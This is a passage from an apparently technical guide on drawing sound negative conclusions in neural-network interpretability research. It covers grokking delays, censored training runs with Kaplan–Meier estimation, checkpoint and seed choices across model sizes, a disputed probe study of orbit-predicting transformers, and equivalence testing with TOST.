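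Learning times differ far more between training settings than between seeds. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small networks on modular addition and division, using 384 combinations of task, network width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero). Each combination was run once, with a single seed, for at most 150,000 steps. Training became unstable in 28 runs, and 297 of the other 356 learned to solve more than 95% of the test problems. The delay between fitting the training examples and solving new ones ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000.

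Kataria then repeated ten of the settings with five seeds each. In the median setting, the standard deviation of the learning time was only 8% of its mean. The text gives 18% as the largest value, but the results table includes one setting with 68%, where one of the five runs didn't learn the task. The other four needed only about 350 steps on average, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the failure.

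Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, found a similar pattern. Delays varied 41-fold across 26 runs with different settings, but by only about 20% between seeds in the same setting. Their formula for the delay is

```
delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V_mem = sum of the squared weights when the network has fitted its training examples
V*    = sum of the squared weights when it begins to solve new problems
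η, λ  = learning rate and weight decay
κ     = a constant, measured once for each architecture
```

Suppose κ is 0.25, η is 0.001, λ is 1, and the sum of squared weights has to fall from 11,900 to 2,500. The formula then gives a delay of about 3,100 steps. If λ is 0.1 and nothing else changes, the delay is about 31,000 steps. A study that stopped at 20,000 steps would find that the first setting works and the second doesn't. On 26 runs that Truong and colleagues hadn't used to fit the constants, the formula's predictions were off by 18% on average.

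When seeds agree this closely, they also fail together. Suppose learning times in some setting follow a normal distribution with a mean of 150,000 steps and a standard deviation of 18% of that:

| Runs stop at step | Share of runs that have learned the task | Chance that ten runs all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% | 72% |
| 150,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 200,000 | 97% | less than 0.1% |

Kataria describes a setting with weak weight decay and a low learning rate in which success within 150,000 steps depends on chance. With a limit of 100,000 steps, most studies of ten runs would find only failures, and doubling the length of a single run would be more informative than training ten new seeds.

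Longer training doesn't work with every training setup, however. Truong and colleagues let networks fit their training examples and then either switched off weight decay or held the overall size of the weights constant. None of these six runs learned to solve new problems, while all three unaltered runs did. The formula predicts this, because the delay grows without limit as λ approaches zero. But two of Ootani's ten runs without any weight decay did learn to add, so this may not hold for other networks.

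### Runs that stop before the feature appears

When a run stops at step 100,000 without having learned the feature, we know only that it would have needed more steps or would never have learned it. Statisticians call such a run censored. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and their methods work for training runs too.

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a run still lacks the feature after step t. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates it from a mixture of finished and censored runs:

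```
S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all steps tᵢ ≤ t at which a run learned the feature

dᵢ = number of runs that learned it at step tᵢ
nᵢ = number of runs still training without it just before tᵢ
```

Suppose a researcher trains ten runs. Four learn the feature, after 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 70,000 steps. The other six end without learning it. Two of these end at step 30,000 and two at step 50,000 because the computing time ran out, and the last two reach the planned limit of 100,000 steps.

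| Step | Runs still training without the feature | Runs that learn it | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 20,000 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 |
| 40,000 | 6 | 1 | 0.80 × 5/6 = 0.67 |
| 70,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44 |

The second column counts a censored run only until the run stops. The method estimates that 56% of runs learn the feature within 100,000 steps. The median learning time is 70,000 steps, the first point at which S(t) falls below one half.

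Simpler calculations are misleading. If the researcher leaves out the six stopped runs, every remaining run learns the feature, in 35,000 steps on average. This is half the estimated median, because slow runs are the most likely to be stopped before they learn it. If the researcher instead counts the six as permanent failures, the success rate is 40%, which is too low because four of them never had the full 100,000 steps.

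With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that learn the feature within 100,000 steps is still wide, at about 23% to 92% (calculated on the log-log scale).

The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to whether or when it would have learned the feature. If the researcher stopped the four runs early because they looked unpromising, the 56% estimate is probably too high. Without this assumption, we can conclude only that between four and eight of the ten runs would have learned the feature by step 100,000.

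The estimate doesn't cover later steps. The last two runs might have learned the feature at step 110,000, or they might never have learned it. If no run learns the feature, S(t) stays at 1, and the researcher has to use the bound for zero successes, applied to learning within the number of steps that all the runs completed.

#### How published studies treat stopped runs

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how quickly small transformers memorize random labels, using ten seeds for each combination of model width and dataset. 3,324 runs succeeded within the limit of 5,000 passes, and 1,076 didn't. The published averages include only the successful runs, and Song and Ye say that these averages describe completion within the limit.

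Leaving out the stopped runs barely affects most of the averages. Of the 1,076 stopped runs, 1,050 come from the 105 combinations, out of 440, in which no run succeeded. Only the other 26 come from combinations that have an average. However, the combinations in which every run was too slow are missing from the results.

Kataria first used the 297 successful runs to estimate how learning time depends on the settings, then checked the result with a survival model that treats the other 59 runs as censored. The effects had the same directions in both analyses. In the survival model, a run that hasn't yet learned the task becomes about a third more likely to learn it at the next step each time the number of training steps doubles. This is a reason to train for longer, but the model assumes that every run eventually learns, so we can't use it to determine whether some never do.

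The paper also claims that weak weight decay suppresses learning "regardless of training duration". No run lasted longer than 150,000 steps, so the experiment can't support this. The experiment also contains a counterexample: in one setting with the weakest weight decay, the model learned its task with all five seeds, after about 13,000 steps on average.

### More steps or more data

A training budget consists of steps and data, and a network can lack either. In one of Ootani's tasks, the model had to give the last digit of a·b + c·d for four single-digit numbers. There are 10,000 such problems, and the share of them in the training data made an enormous difference:

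| Share of problems used for training | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| About 8% | 0 of 10 |
| 20% | 4 of 10 |
| 30% | 10 of 10 |
| 40% | 5 of 5 |

More seeds would not have corrected the first result. Another twenty runs at 8% would probably all have failed, and a researcher could then have reported with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in ten learns the task. That would be correct for training on 800 problems in this way, but it would be wrong about what the network can learn.

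The table doesn't prove that the amount of data made the difference, though. Ootani fixed the number of passes through the training data, and each step used 16 problems. A pass through 800 problems takes 50 steps and a pass through 4,000 takes 250, so the runs at 40% had up to five times as many steps. 8% isn't a strict minimum either, because some runs learned the task from about that many problems when Ootani increased the weight decay.

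Kataria's experiment better separates the effect of more data from the effect of more steps. Each step used the whole training set, so runs with more data didn't get more steps. Doubling the data still cut the number of steps needed to about a quarter. If the same relation held for Ootani's model, which nobody has tested, runs with 8% of the data would have needed about 27 times as many steps as runs with 40%, but they got a fifth as many.

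By that reasoning, the ten failures may have been due to too little training. But a theory from Varma and colleagues, which Ootani cites, implies that below some critical amount of data, memorizing the examples is more efficient for the network than learning the rule, so longer training would never help.

To find out whether a feature is missing because training was too short or because the dataset was too small, a researcher can train on a small and a large dataset, each for a small and a large number of steps. If the feature appears with the small dataset after long training, the first runs were too short. If it appears only with the large dataset, even for the same number of steps, the small dataset was the problem, at least up to the longest training tried. Large language models are often trained on most of their text only once, so more steps also means more data. Researchers who report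 a negative result about such a model should give both the number of steps and the amount of data.

### Features that appear before the behaviour changes

A network's performance on a task is a poor guide to when to start probing. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and searching a graph. They trained each network for at most one pass through its training data, so it couldn't memorize its examples first, as networks do in grokking. In six of the tasks, the loss fell slowly or barely at all over a wide range of computing budgets, and then dropped quickly.

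The researchers looked for intermediate results of the standard algorithms. In binary addition, for example, 1 + 1 gives 0 and a carry of 1, which we need for the next digit. For each task, they chose one model size and kept the best run at each computing budget. They trained a separate linear probe for every layer and position, using 10,000 new examples, and compared these probes with probes on a network with random weights.

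Probes could read some of the intermediate results while the task loss was still high. In the addition task, for example, they could read the carries for the first few digits before the network could do the sums. The same happened within single training runs. Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features" and suggest that the loss stays high because a network needs all the parts of a calculation before its answers improve much.

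To test whether networks use these features, the researchers deleted the probe's direction from the activations. For 16-digit addition, deleting the carry direction raised the loss from less than one billionth to 0.03, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. This shows that these networks used the carry once they had mastered addition, but it doesn't show whether they used it earlier in training, when the loss was still high.

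The study also kept only the best run at each budget, which limits what we can conclude. The run with the lowest loss may be closest to a breakthrough, and so most likely to contain quiet features. The study shows that features can appear before performance improves, but we can't use it to estimate how many runs would show this.

Networks don't always develop features during the delay before test accuracy rises. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, tracked hand-designed measures of two networks' internal features. In a network learning modular addition, the measure kept changing while test accuracy stayed flat. In a network learning to distinguish ordered from disordered patterns in a simple model of a magnet, the researchers found no sign of development until test accuracy rose. Their measures may have missed something, but a probe used before that rise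 could well have found nothing because the features had not yet developed.

Manning-Coe and colleagues turned delayed learning into steady learning by starting from smaller weights. Networks trained either way ended up with the same features, so two networks that differ halfway through training may only be learning at different speeds.

### A signal that forms and then fades

Later checkpoints aren't always better. Many of the quiet features became harder to read again in the networks with the largest computing budgets, even though these networks did the tasks well. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks had switched to other representations, but didn't investigate this. Someone who probed only the best-trained network could have concluded that such networks never learn these features.

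Carmichael reports a more dramatic case in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The probes tested for the error signal described earlier, which counts as missing at scores of 0.15 or less.

| Training step | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 2,000 | 0.288 | 0.231 |
| 4,000 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| 8,000 | 0.242 | 0.156 |
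| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

Both models had a clear signal at the first checkpoint. A researcher would have reported it missing from both at step 16,000 and present in both at step 64,000. By the end, only the smaller model had it. Both models became much better at predicting text over the same period, and the larger one ended up slightly better than the smaller one, so a researcher could not have told from the training loss that the signal was fading.

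Carmichael concludes that the model's design determines whether training preserves the signal. At the end of training, three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored between 0.100 and 0.106, while six models with other designs scored between 0.21 and 0.38.

These results come from few independent training runs. Each score averages seven probe seeds on one checkpoint, and each model was trained only once. Three runs support the claim that this design ends training with a weak signal. Only one run, Pythia 1.4B, supports the claim that the signal forms early and fades later. The only other run that Carmichael followed through training, the 1B model, kept its signal.

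All three models scored low, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. If the scores were unrelated to design, these three models would have a 1 in 84 chance of being the lowest of the nine. But this calculation is valid only if the researcher chose the grouping before seeing the scores. The 1.4B model's score also rose from 0.113 to 0.214 and then fell to 0.125, so its low final value may partly reflect when training ended.

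Anyone could test the claim further without training a model. Van der Wal and colleagues' public collection includes ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which has the same 24 layers and 16 heads, with checkpoints from throughout training. If the signal formed and faded in all ten, we could be 95% confident that it does so in at least 74% of such runs.

### Choosing checkpoints and deciding when to stop

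Together, these studies suggest the following rules:

1. **Decide what counts as learned before training.** Fix the score that a run has to reach, and whether it has to hold that score at the next checkpoint too. Small choices matter here. Song and Ye found that the time to memorize a dataset was 2 to 14 times shorter when they measured accuracy after each pass with dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) turned off.
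2. **Save checkpoints both early and late.** Doubling the interval each time covers the early phase cheaply, but leaves large gaps near the end, where a feature may fade. It helps to add evenly spaced checkpoints in the second half, and to probe more of them wherever the score changes sharply.
3. **Search all the layers again at each checkpoint.** In Pythia 1.4B, the best layer for the error signal moved from 17 or 18 to between 10 and 13, and later back to 17. A probe fixed at layer 17 could have mistaken a move for a loss.
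4. **Don't stop because the loss or the probe score is flat.** Both can stay flat for most of training. A better guide is an easier version of the same problem, with more data for example, in which runs do learn the feature. The researcher can measure how learning time grows as the problem gets harder, and set the limit well beyond the predicted time.
5. **If every run fails, make a few runs much longer before adding seeds.** Training two of ten runs for four times as long costs as much as six new runs. Many recipes lower the learning rate almost to zero by the planned end, so these runs may have to start again with a longer schedule.
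6. **Report where each run stopped and why.** Other researchers can then treat the stopped runs as censored, and check whether anyone ended the unpromising ones early.

The claim a researcher can make also depends on which checkpoints they probe. Probing only the final checkpoint can show that a feature is absent at the end of training. To claim that the feature never appeared, the researcher has to probe checkpoints from throughout the run, and even then they would miss a feature that appeared and disappeared between two checkpoints.

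## Varying model size and training recipe

Longer training can't help a network that is too small to represent a feature, and it may not help one whose training recipe favours a different solution. Before claiming that an architecture doesn't learn a feature, a researcher therefore has to try several model sizes and recipes, with more than one seed for each.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers at each of many sizes to see how size and seed interact. They scored the networks' answers and trained no probes, so their results are about behaviour.

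### Hundreds of training runs at each size

Each network learned one of two tasks. In the counting task, it receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the sum backwards, with extra markers that show which digits belong together. The researchers tested the networks on longer problems than those in the training data. Counting went up to 60 numbers, compared with at most 30 in training, and addition went up to 40 digits, compared with at most 35.

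The experiments used 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. They varied width (the number of attention heads in each layer) separately from depth (the number of layers). For addition, width ranged from 1 to 12 heads in a six-layer network, and depth from 1 to 12 layers in a network with eight heads per layer. The networks converged on problems of the lengths used in training, but no run lasted longer than 30,000 steps, so longer training might still have produced a very late improvement, as in grokking.

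At many sizes the outcomes were bimodal. Some runs solved most of the longer problems, others solved almost none, and few fell in between. In the addition task, the most common accuracy jumped from near zero to a high value at one size. The average accuracy over all runs rose much more gradually, and the share of runs with an accuracy above 20% mostly did too.

Scaling studies usually train one network per size, which hides this pattern. When Zhao and colleagues plotted counting accuracy against size for single seeds, accuracy jumped with one seed and rose steadily with another, despite identical data and hyperparameters. The shape of each curve is not a property of its seed, because the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

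### The smallest size that can succeed and the size that usually does

In the addition task, highly accurate runs first appeared at two heads or at three layers. Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity, the smallest size at which a network can learn the task. Success became the most common outcome only at larger sizes, so networks between these sizes can learn the task but usually don't.

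An invented example shows how one run per size confuses the two. Suppose that the share of successful runs rises with size as in the second column:

| Relative size | Share of runs that succeed | Chance that a study with one run per size has its first success here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 30% | 27% |
| 8 | 60% | 38% |
| 16 | 90% | 23% |

The smallest model that can represent the feature is size 2, and most runs succeed at size 8 and above. Only one study in ten would identify size 2 as the minimum. Nearly nine in ten would report a larger minimum, and the rest would have no successful runs. In about a quarter of the studies, a larger model would fail even though a smaller one succeeded, which could look like harm from scaling.

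A claim that networks of a given size can't learn a feature needs many runs at that size, as many as any other claim that success is rare. Even 200 failures in 200 runs are consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5%, so the true minimum capacity for addition could be smaller than the one observed.

Varying model size also has to involve more than changing the number of parameters. Single-layer networks learned to count almost perfectly at the training lengths, but all of them failed at length 60, however wide they were. A researcher who had only added width could have concluded that transformers don't learn to count beyond the training lengths.

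Testing one larger model isn't a safe check either. In four-layer networks, average counting accuracy fell as width increased over a certain range, then rose again. Within that range, fewer runs succeeded as width increased, but the successful runs kept getting better.

A third experiment, on English grammar, shows that small and large networks can fail in different ways. Zhao and colleagues trained language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network that moves the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that moves whichever auxiliary comes first produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit all the questions in the training data. With one mix of training sentences, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences that separate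 the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Someone who trained only one six-layer network, and got one of these, would have thought the larger size was worse.

### Larger language models

Training hundreds of large language models is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomised the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, then continued training the whole model. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They used 80 reinitialisations for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

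| Model | Share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | Around or above 25% in all runs |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | Around or above 25% in all runs |

Adding more data of the right kind had much the same effect as using a larger model, so a failure at one model size may be due to a shortage of that data.

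Reinitialising the upper layers only roughly imitates fresh training. All the runs of one model start from the same pretrained weights, as Ootani's fine-tuning runs do, so they count as a single run for a claim about pretraining. The low scores are also weak evidence about what the models know. Guessing gives 25%, so a model near 0% has failed to answer in the required format, and a probe on its lower layers might well have found the right answers.

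*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from full pretraining, using the public collection of fifty Pythia runs. The evidence is again behavioural, since a task counted as learned if the final model's most probable next token was correct on one test prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete a repeated string, but all ten seeds did at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Working out which of two named people a sentence refers to was harder, and most seeds could not do it even at about the size of GPT-2 Small.

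### Are sudden gains an artefact of the metric?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a different explanation of sudden gains with size. The survey *Emergence* (2025) quotes their claim that such gains appear "due to the researcher's choice of metric" and not because the model's behaviour changes fundamentally. A metric that counts only fully correct answers can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a network has to write ten digits and its errors are independent. If it gets each digit right 70% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time.

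If this explained the bimodal outcomes as well, the two groups of runs should merge under a continuous measure. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing exact accuracy with

```
error = average over test problems of (the largest loss on any token of the answer)
```

The loss on a token is high when the network gives the correct token a low probability. The researchers used the largest loss on any token because mistakes are rare within a long answer and averaging would hide them. On the addition task, the runs still fell into separate groups, both with this measure and with the lowest probability that the network gave to any correct token. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out.

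For the smaller Qwen model trained with 10% MMLU, Hartigan's dip test rejected a single-peaked distribution for the loss on MMLU (p < 0.001). The test measures how far the results are from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. For some other mixtures, groups were visible in the loss but not in accuracy, because all the failed runs scored about 0%.

A continuous measure alone isn't enough to show that the groups are real, because a steep scale can push runs towards its two ends even if the underlying skill varies smoothly. The evidence is stronger because the groups appeared on several measures, and because the overall training losses of 80 language models formed a single smooth peak. Baherwani and colleagues also report that the probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints.

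These findings show that some sudden gains are real, but they don't refute the general warning about metrics. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer's group found that 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in a large benchmark stayed sharp under other metrics. The warning applies to probes too. Anyone who compares probe accuracy across model sizes should also report the probe's loss, which can improve long before its top prediction changes.

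### Networks that are large enough but don't find the solution

When a network fails to learn a task, a researcher can test whether it is too small by giving it a hint during training. Baherwani and colleagues did this on a task in which each output bit depends on whether a fixed subset of the 16 input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With subsets of eight bits, a transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps, so it was already large enough and had failed because it couldn't find those bits.

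Adding layers made training less successful. With subsets of three bits, a one-layer network reliably solved the task, but networks with 8 or 12 layers hadn't solved it after 10,000 steps. With 32 input bits, ordinary transformers made no progress, but an MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through learned weights instead of attention, did.

Something similar may happen inside language models. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from a Pythia checkpoint that had just learned a task and copied them into the previous checkpoint. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so much of the remaining computation was probably already in place. However, they chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt, which probably exaggerates the recovery.

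### A disputed negative result: gravity in a model of planetary orbits

Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance:

```
F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²
```

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newtonian mechanics. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

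Their main test is called an inductive-bias probe, but unlike an ordinary probe it fine-tunes the whole network:

1. Create 100 small datasets. In each one, the target is a different linear function of the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Ask every copy for predictions on the same new inputs, and measure how similar the predictions for inputs i and j are:

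```
similarity(i, j) = −(average over copies of (prediction for i − prediction for j)²)
```

4. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state.

A network that generalises through the Newtonian state should treat two inputs as similar when the oracle does. This network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

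Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, with labels for 1% of the positions, but its predictions were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in simulated systems, and searched for formulas that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when it was run on an oracle's predictions.

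The 100 fine-tuned copies and the five formulas are not separate training runs, and the paper does not report the number of pretraining seeds. It does describe a second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, that also failed. The paper lacks a positive control to show that fine-tuning would bring out Newton's law in a transformer that had learned it. The oracle's success shows only that the labels are sufficient for a predictor that already has the state.

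#### Changing the recipe

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suspected that the bins caused the problem. Each bin starts with a random embedding, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the checkpoint Vafa's group released, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its embedding with an R² of only 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), that is a typical error of about 11 AU. The network predicted positions far more precisely than this, so it must have distinguished the bins in a way that the linear probe missed. Liu's group accept that the map from embedding to coordinate could be nonlinear.

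To find out when such a map forms, they trained small transformers on points from sine waves and fitted the formula

```
1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^1.33

D = number of training tokens
V = number of bins
```

| Bins | Training tokens | R² from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6,400 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 6,400 | 0.78 |
| 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.99 |

Doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same R². The formula doesn't extend to the original orbit model, though. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives an R² of almost exactly 1, but the model's actual R² was 0.86. In larger tests, Liu and colleagues found that the gains from more data slowed markedly. Increasing the embedding size from 32 to 768 brought little improvement and sometimes made the map worse, while using fewer bins helped a lot.

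They then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and trained the network to minimise squared error. Vafa's group had tried this and found it worked less well, possibly because small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely prevented this. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every amount of data tested.

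The last change was to the context length, the number of past positions that the network can use. For short time steps, Newton's laws give the next position from only two:

```
r(t + Δt) ≈ 2·r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²
```

The acceleration a(t) is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees two positions has to compute something like it, but a network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Linear probes on the activations, at the best layer for each quantity, gave these results:

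| Context length | R² for force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | More accurate |

The network with the better forecasts therefore had the less precise linear code for force. With an R² of 0.9, force is still far from absent, but it is hard to tell how much of that R² is due to training without running the same probes on an untrained network.

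The task was also easier than the original one. It had one planet, one time step and a fixed Sun of constant mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original data, the masses varied from system to system.

#### Did fine-tuning damage the representation?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, kept the original recipe and questioned the test. They repeated the experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer and compared several ways of reading out the force on 50 test sets unlike the training data:

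| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

They conclude that fine-tuning overwrote what the network had learned. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and after fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most tracked speed and distance less closely.

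The comparison isn't quite fair, because the frozen probe learned from 10,000 trajectories with varied star masses. Some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 may come from the training examples rather than from fine-tuning. The correlations with speed and distance fell by only about 0.15, so "erased" overstates those losses.

The frozen representation was not exactly Newtonian either. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, well below the 0.999 that Liu's group reached on their simpler task. The best formula that Internò and colleagues recovered from the probe's predictions contained 0.1/r² and a leftover sine term.

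#### Which claim survives

The experiments with a context length of 2 overturn the claim that generic transformers can't learn a Newtonian representation of orbits. This claim is broader than what Vafa and colleagues tested, but Liu and colleagues read the original paper as suggesting it. Restricting the transformer to two positions builds in an important fact about Newton's equations, so one can object that the model is hardly generic, but it still had to learn the formula for gravity from data.

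After fine-tuning, the network trained with the original recipe didn't generalise according to Newton's laws, and the success of a different recipe can't refute that negative result. Whether the same network represented force before fine-tuning is a separate question, and the frozen probe suggests that it approximately did.

Liu and colleagues varied context length on its own, so its effect within their set-up is fairly clear. But they also changed the data, the coding, the loss and the test from the original study, so it is harder to say which change made the difference. Neither they nor Internò and colleagues report how many pretraining seeds they used, so the share of runs that would produce each result is unknown.

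In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) compared recipes more cleanly by keeping the bins and the model size (about 109 million parameters) fixed. They trained matched variants with three seeds each, or five in some added controls. Training the network to also predict angular momentum improved its forecasts, although it doesn't use that output when forecasting. Their test with a small number of force labels used only one seed.

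To settle the orbit dispute, someone would have to train short-context and long-context networks on the original data, using several seeds for each context length, and run both the frozen probe and the fine-tuning test on every network. If the short-context networks passed the frozen probe but failed the fine-tuning test, the fine-tuning test would be at fault.

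## Testing for absence instead of failing to find a difference

Suppose a researcher trains five networks with the same recipe, probes each for a feature and subtracts the floor from each accuracy. The gains are 0.00, 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. Their mean is 0.01, and a t-test of whether the true mean gain is zero gives p = 0.23. This result doesn't show that networks trained this way fail to encode the feature above the floor.

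The t-test doesn't support that conclusion. A p-value of 0.23 means that results like these would be unsurprising if the true mean gain were zero. They would be equally unsurprising if it were 0.02, because the observed mean is halfway between zero and 0.02. Small studies often give nonsignificant results even when the feature is there. If such results counted as evidence of absence, researchers could reach that conclusion more easily by training fewer networks.

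Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a nonsignificant result.

Some designs can't produce a significant result. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model several times with each of several methods and asked whether the fine-tuned models differed more from the original than from one another. They proved that if the test uses only the ranking of these distances, k reruns can't guarantee a p-value below 1/(k + 1). With four reruns the limit is 0.2, however large the change.

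One of the methods, a short period of reinforcement learning, improved the model at its task but changed its internal features no more than the reruns differed from one another. Chen and colleagues call this a "non-detection, not an absence" because they ran no equivalence test.

### The margin and the two one-sided tests

No experiment can show that a true difference is exactly zero, but an experiment can show that it is too small to matter. Before the experiment, the researcher fixes a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ, and the researcher claims practical absence only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

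The standard method is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains it as assuming a large enough difference in one direction, then in the other, and trying to falsify both assumptions:

```
t_lower = (d + δ) / SE     tests "the true difference is −δ or lower"
t_upper = (d − δ) / SE     tests "the true difference is +δ or higher"
```

d  = observed mean difference
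SE = its standard error (for n runs, their standard deviation divided by √n)
```

Both tests have to reject their assumption at the 5% level, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. The risk of wrongly claiming absence is still at most 5%, since the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

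With δ = 0.02, the five networks above give an undecided result, because their interval runs from −0.005 to 0.025. If twenty networks had the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.004 to 0.016, and the ordinary t-test would give p = 0.01. The researcher could then say that the gain is real and also that it is too small to matter. Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes:

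| | Interval inside the margin | Interval crosses the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Significantly different from zero** | A real but negligible difference | A real difference that may matter |
| **Not significantly different from zero** | Practical absence | Undecided |

Only the upper test is needed to claim that a feature is "not encoded above the floor". A probe that scores below the floor is no evidence of encoding, so the researcher only has to show that the mean gain is less than δ. The test passes if the upper end of the 90% interval, which is also a one-sided 95% upper bound, is below δ. Comparisons between two recipes or two kinds of probe still need both tests.

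A probe that scores far below the floor easily passes the upper test, but its low score should make the researcher suspicious. The linear probe for disc colour in Othello would have passed, but it scored low because its set of labels was unsuitable.

### Choosing the margin

Knopov and Shvai, in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend using the smallest difference that would change a practical decision as the margin. If nobody knows what that difference is, Lakens allows researchers to use the smallest effect that the study has enough power to rule out. This gives a small study a wide margin. Lakens argues that readers can see from the width how little the study can exclude, but that works only if the margin appears next to the conclusion, including in the abstract.

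For probes, the margin also has to be much smaller than the headroom. In the earlier example with a floor of 97% and a ceiling of 98%, even a network that represents the feature perfectly would pass a test for absence with a margin of two percentage points. Setting the margin as a share of the headroom, say a tenth, is safer. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 90%, the margin would be three points.

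Published studies have chosen their margins in quite different ways:

- *Learned but Not Read* (2026), a study of models that predict eye movements, used 20% of the gain from a known improvement. It took that gain from the same test set, and so calls its margins exploratory.
- *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compared ways of making image classifiers forget a class, partly with linear probes, and used five percentage points.
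- Carmichael compared linear with nonlinear probes for the error signal and used a correlation of 0.03, twice the largest spread among a model's three best layers. This reflects the precision of the measurement more than the size of difference that would matter.

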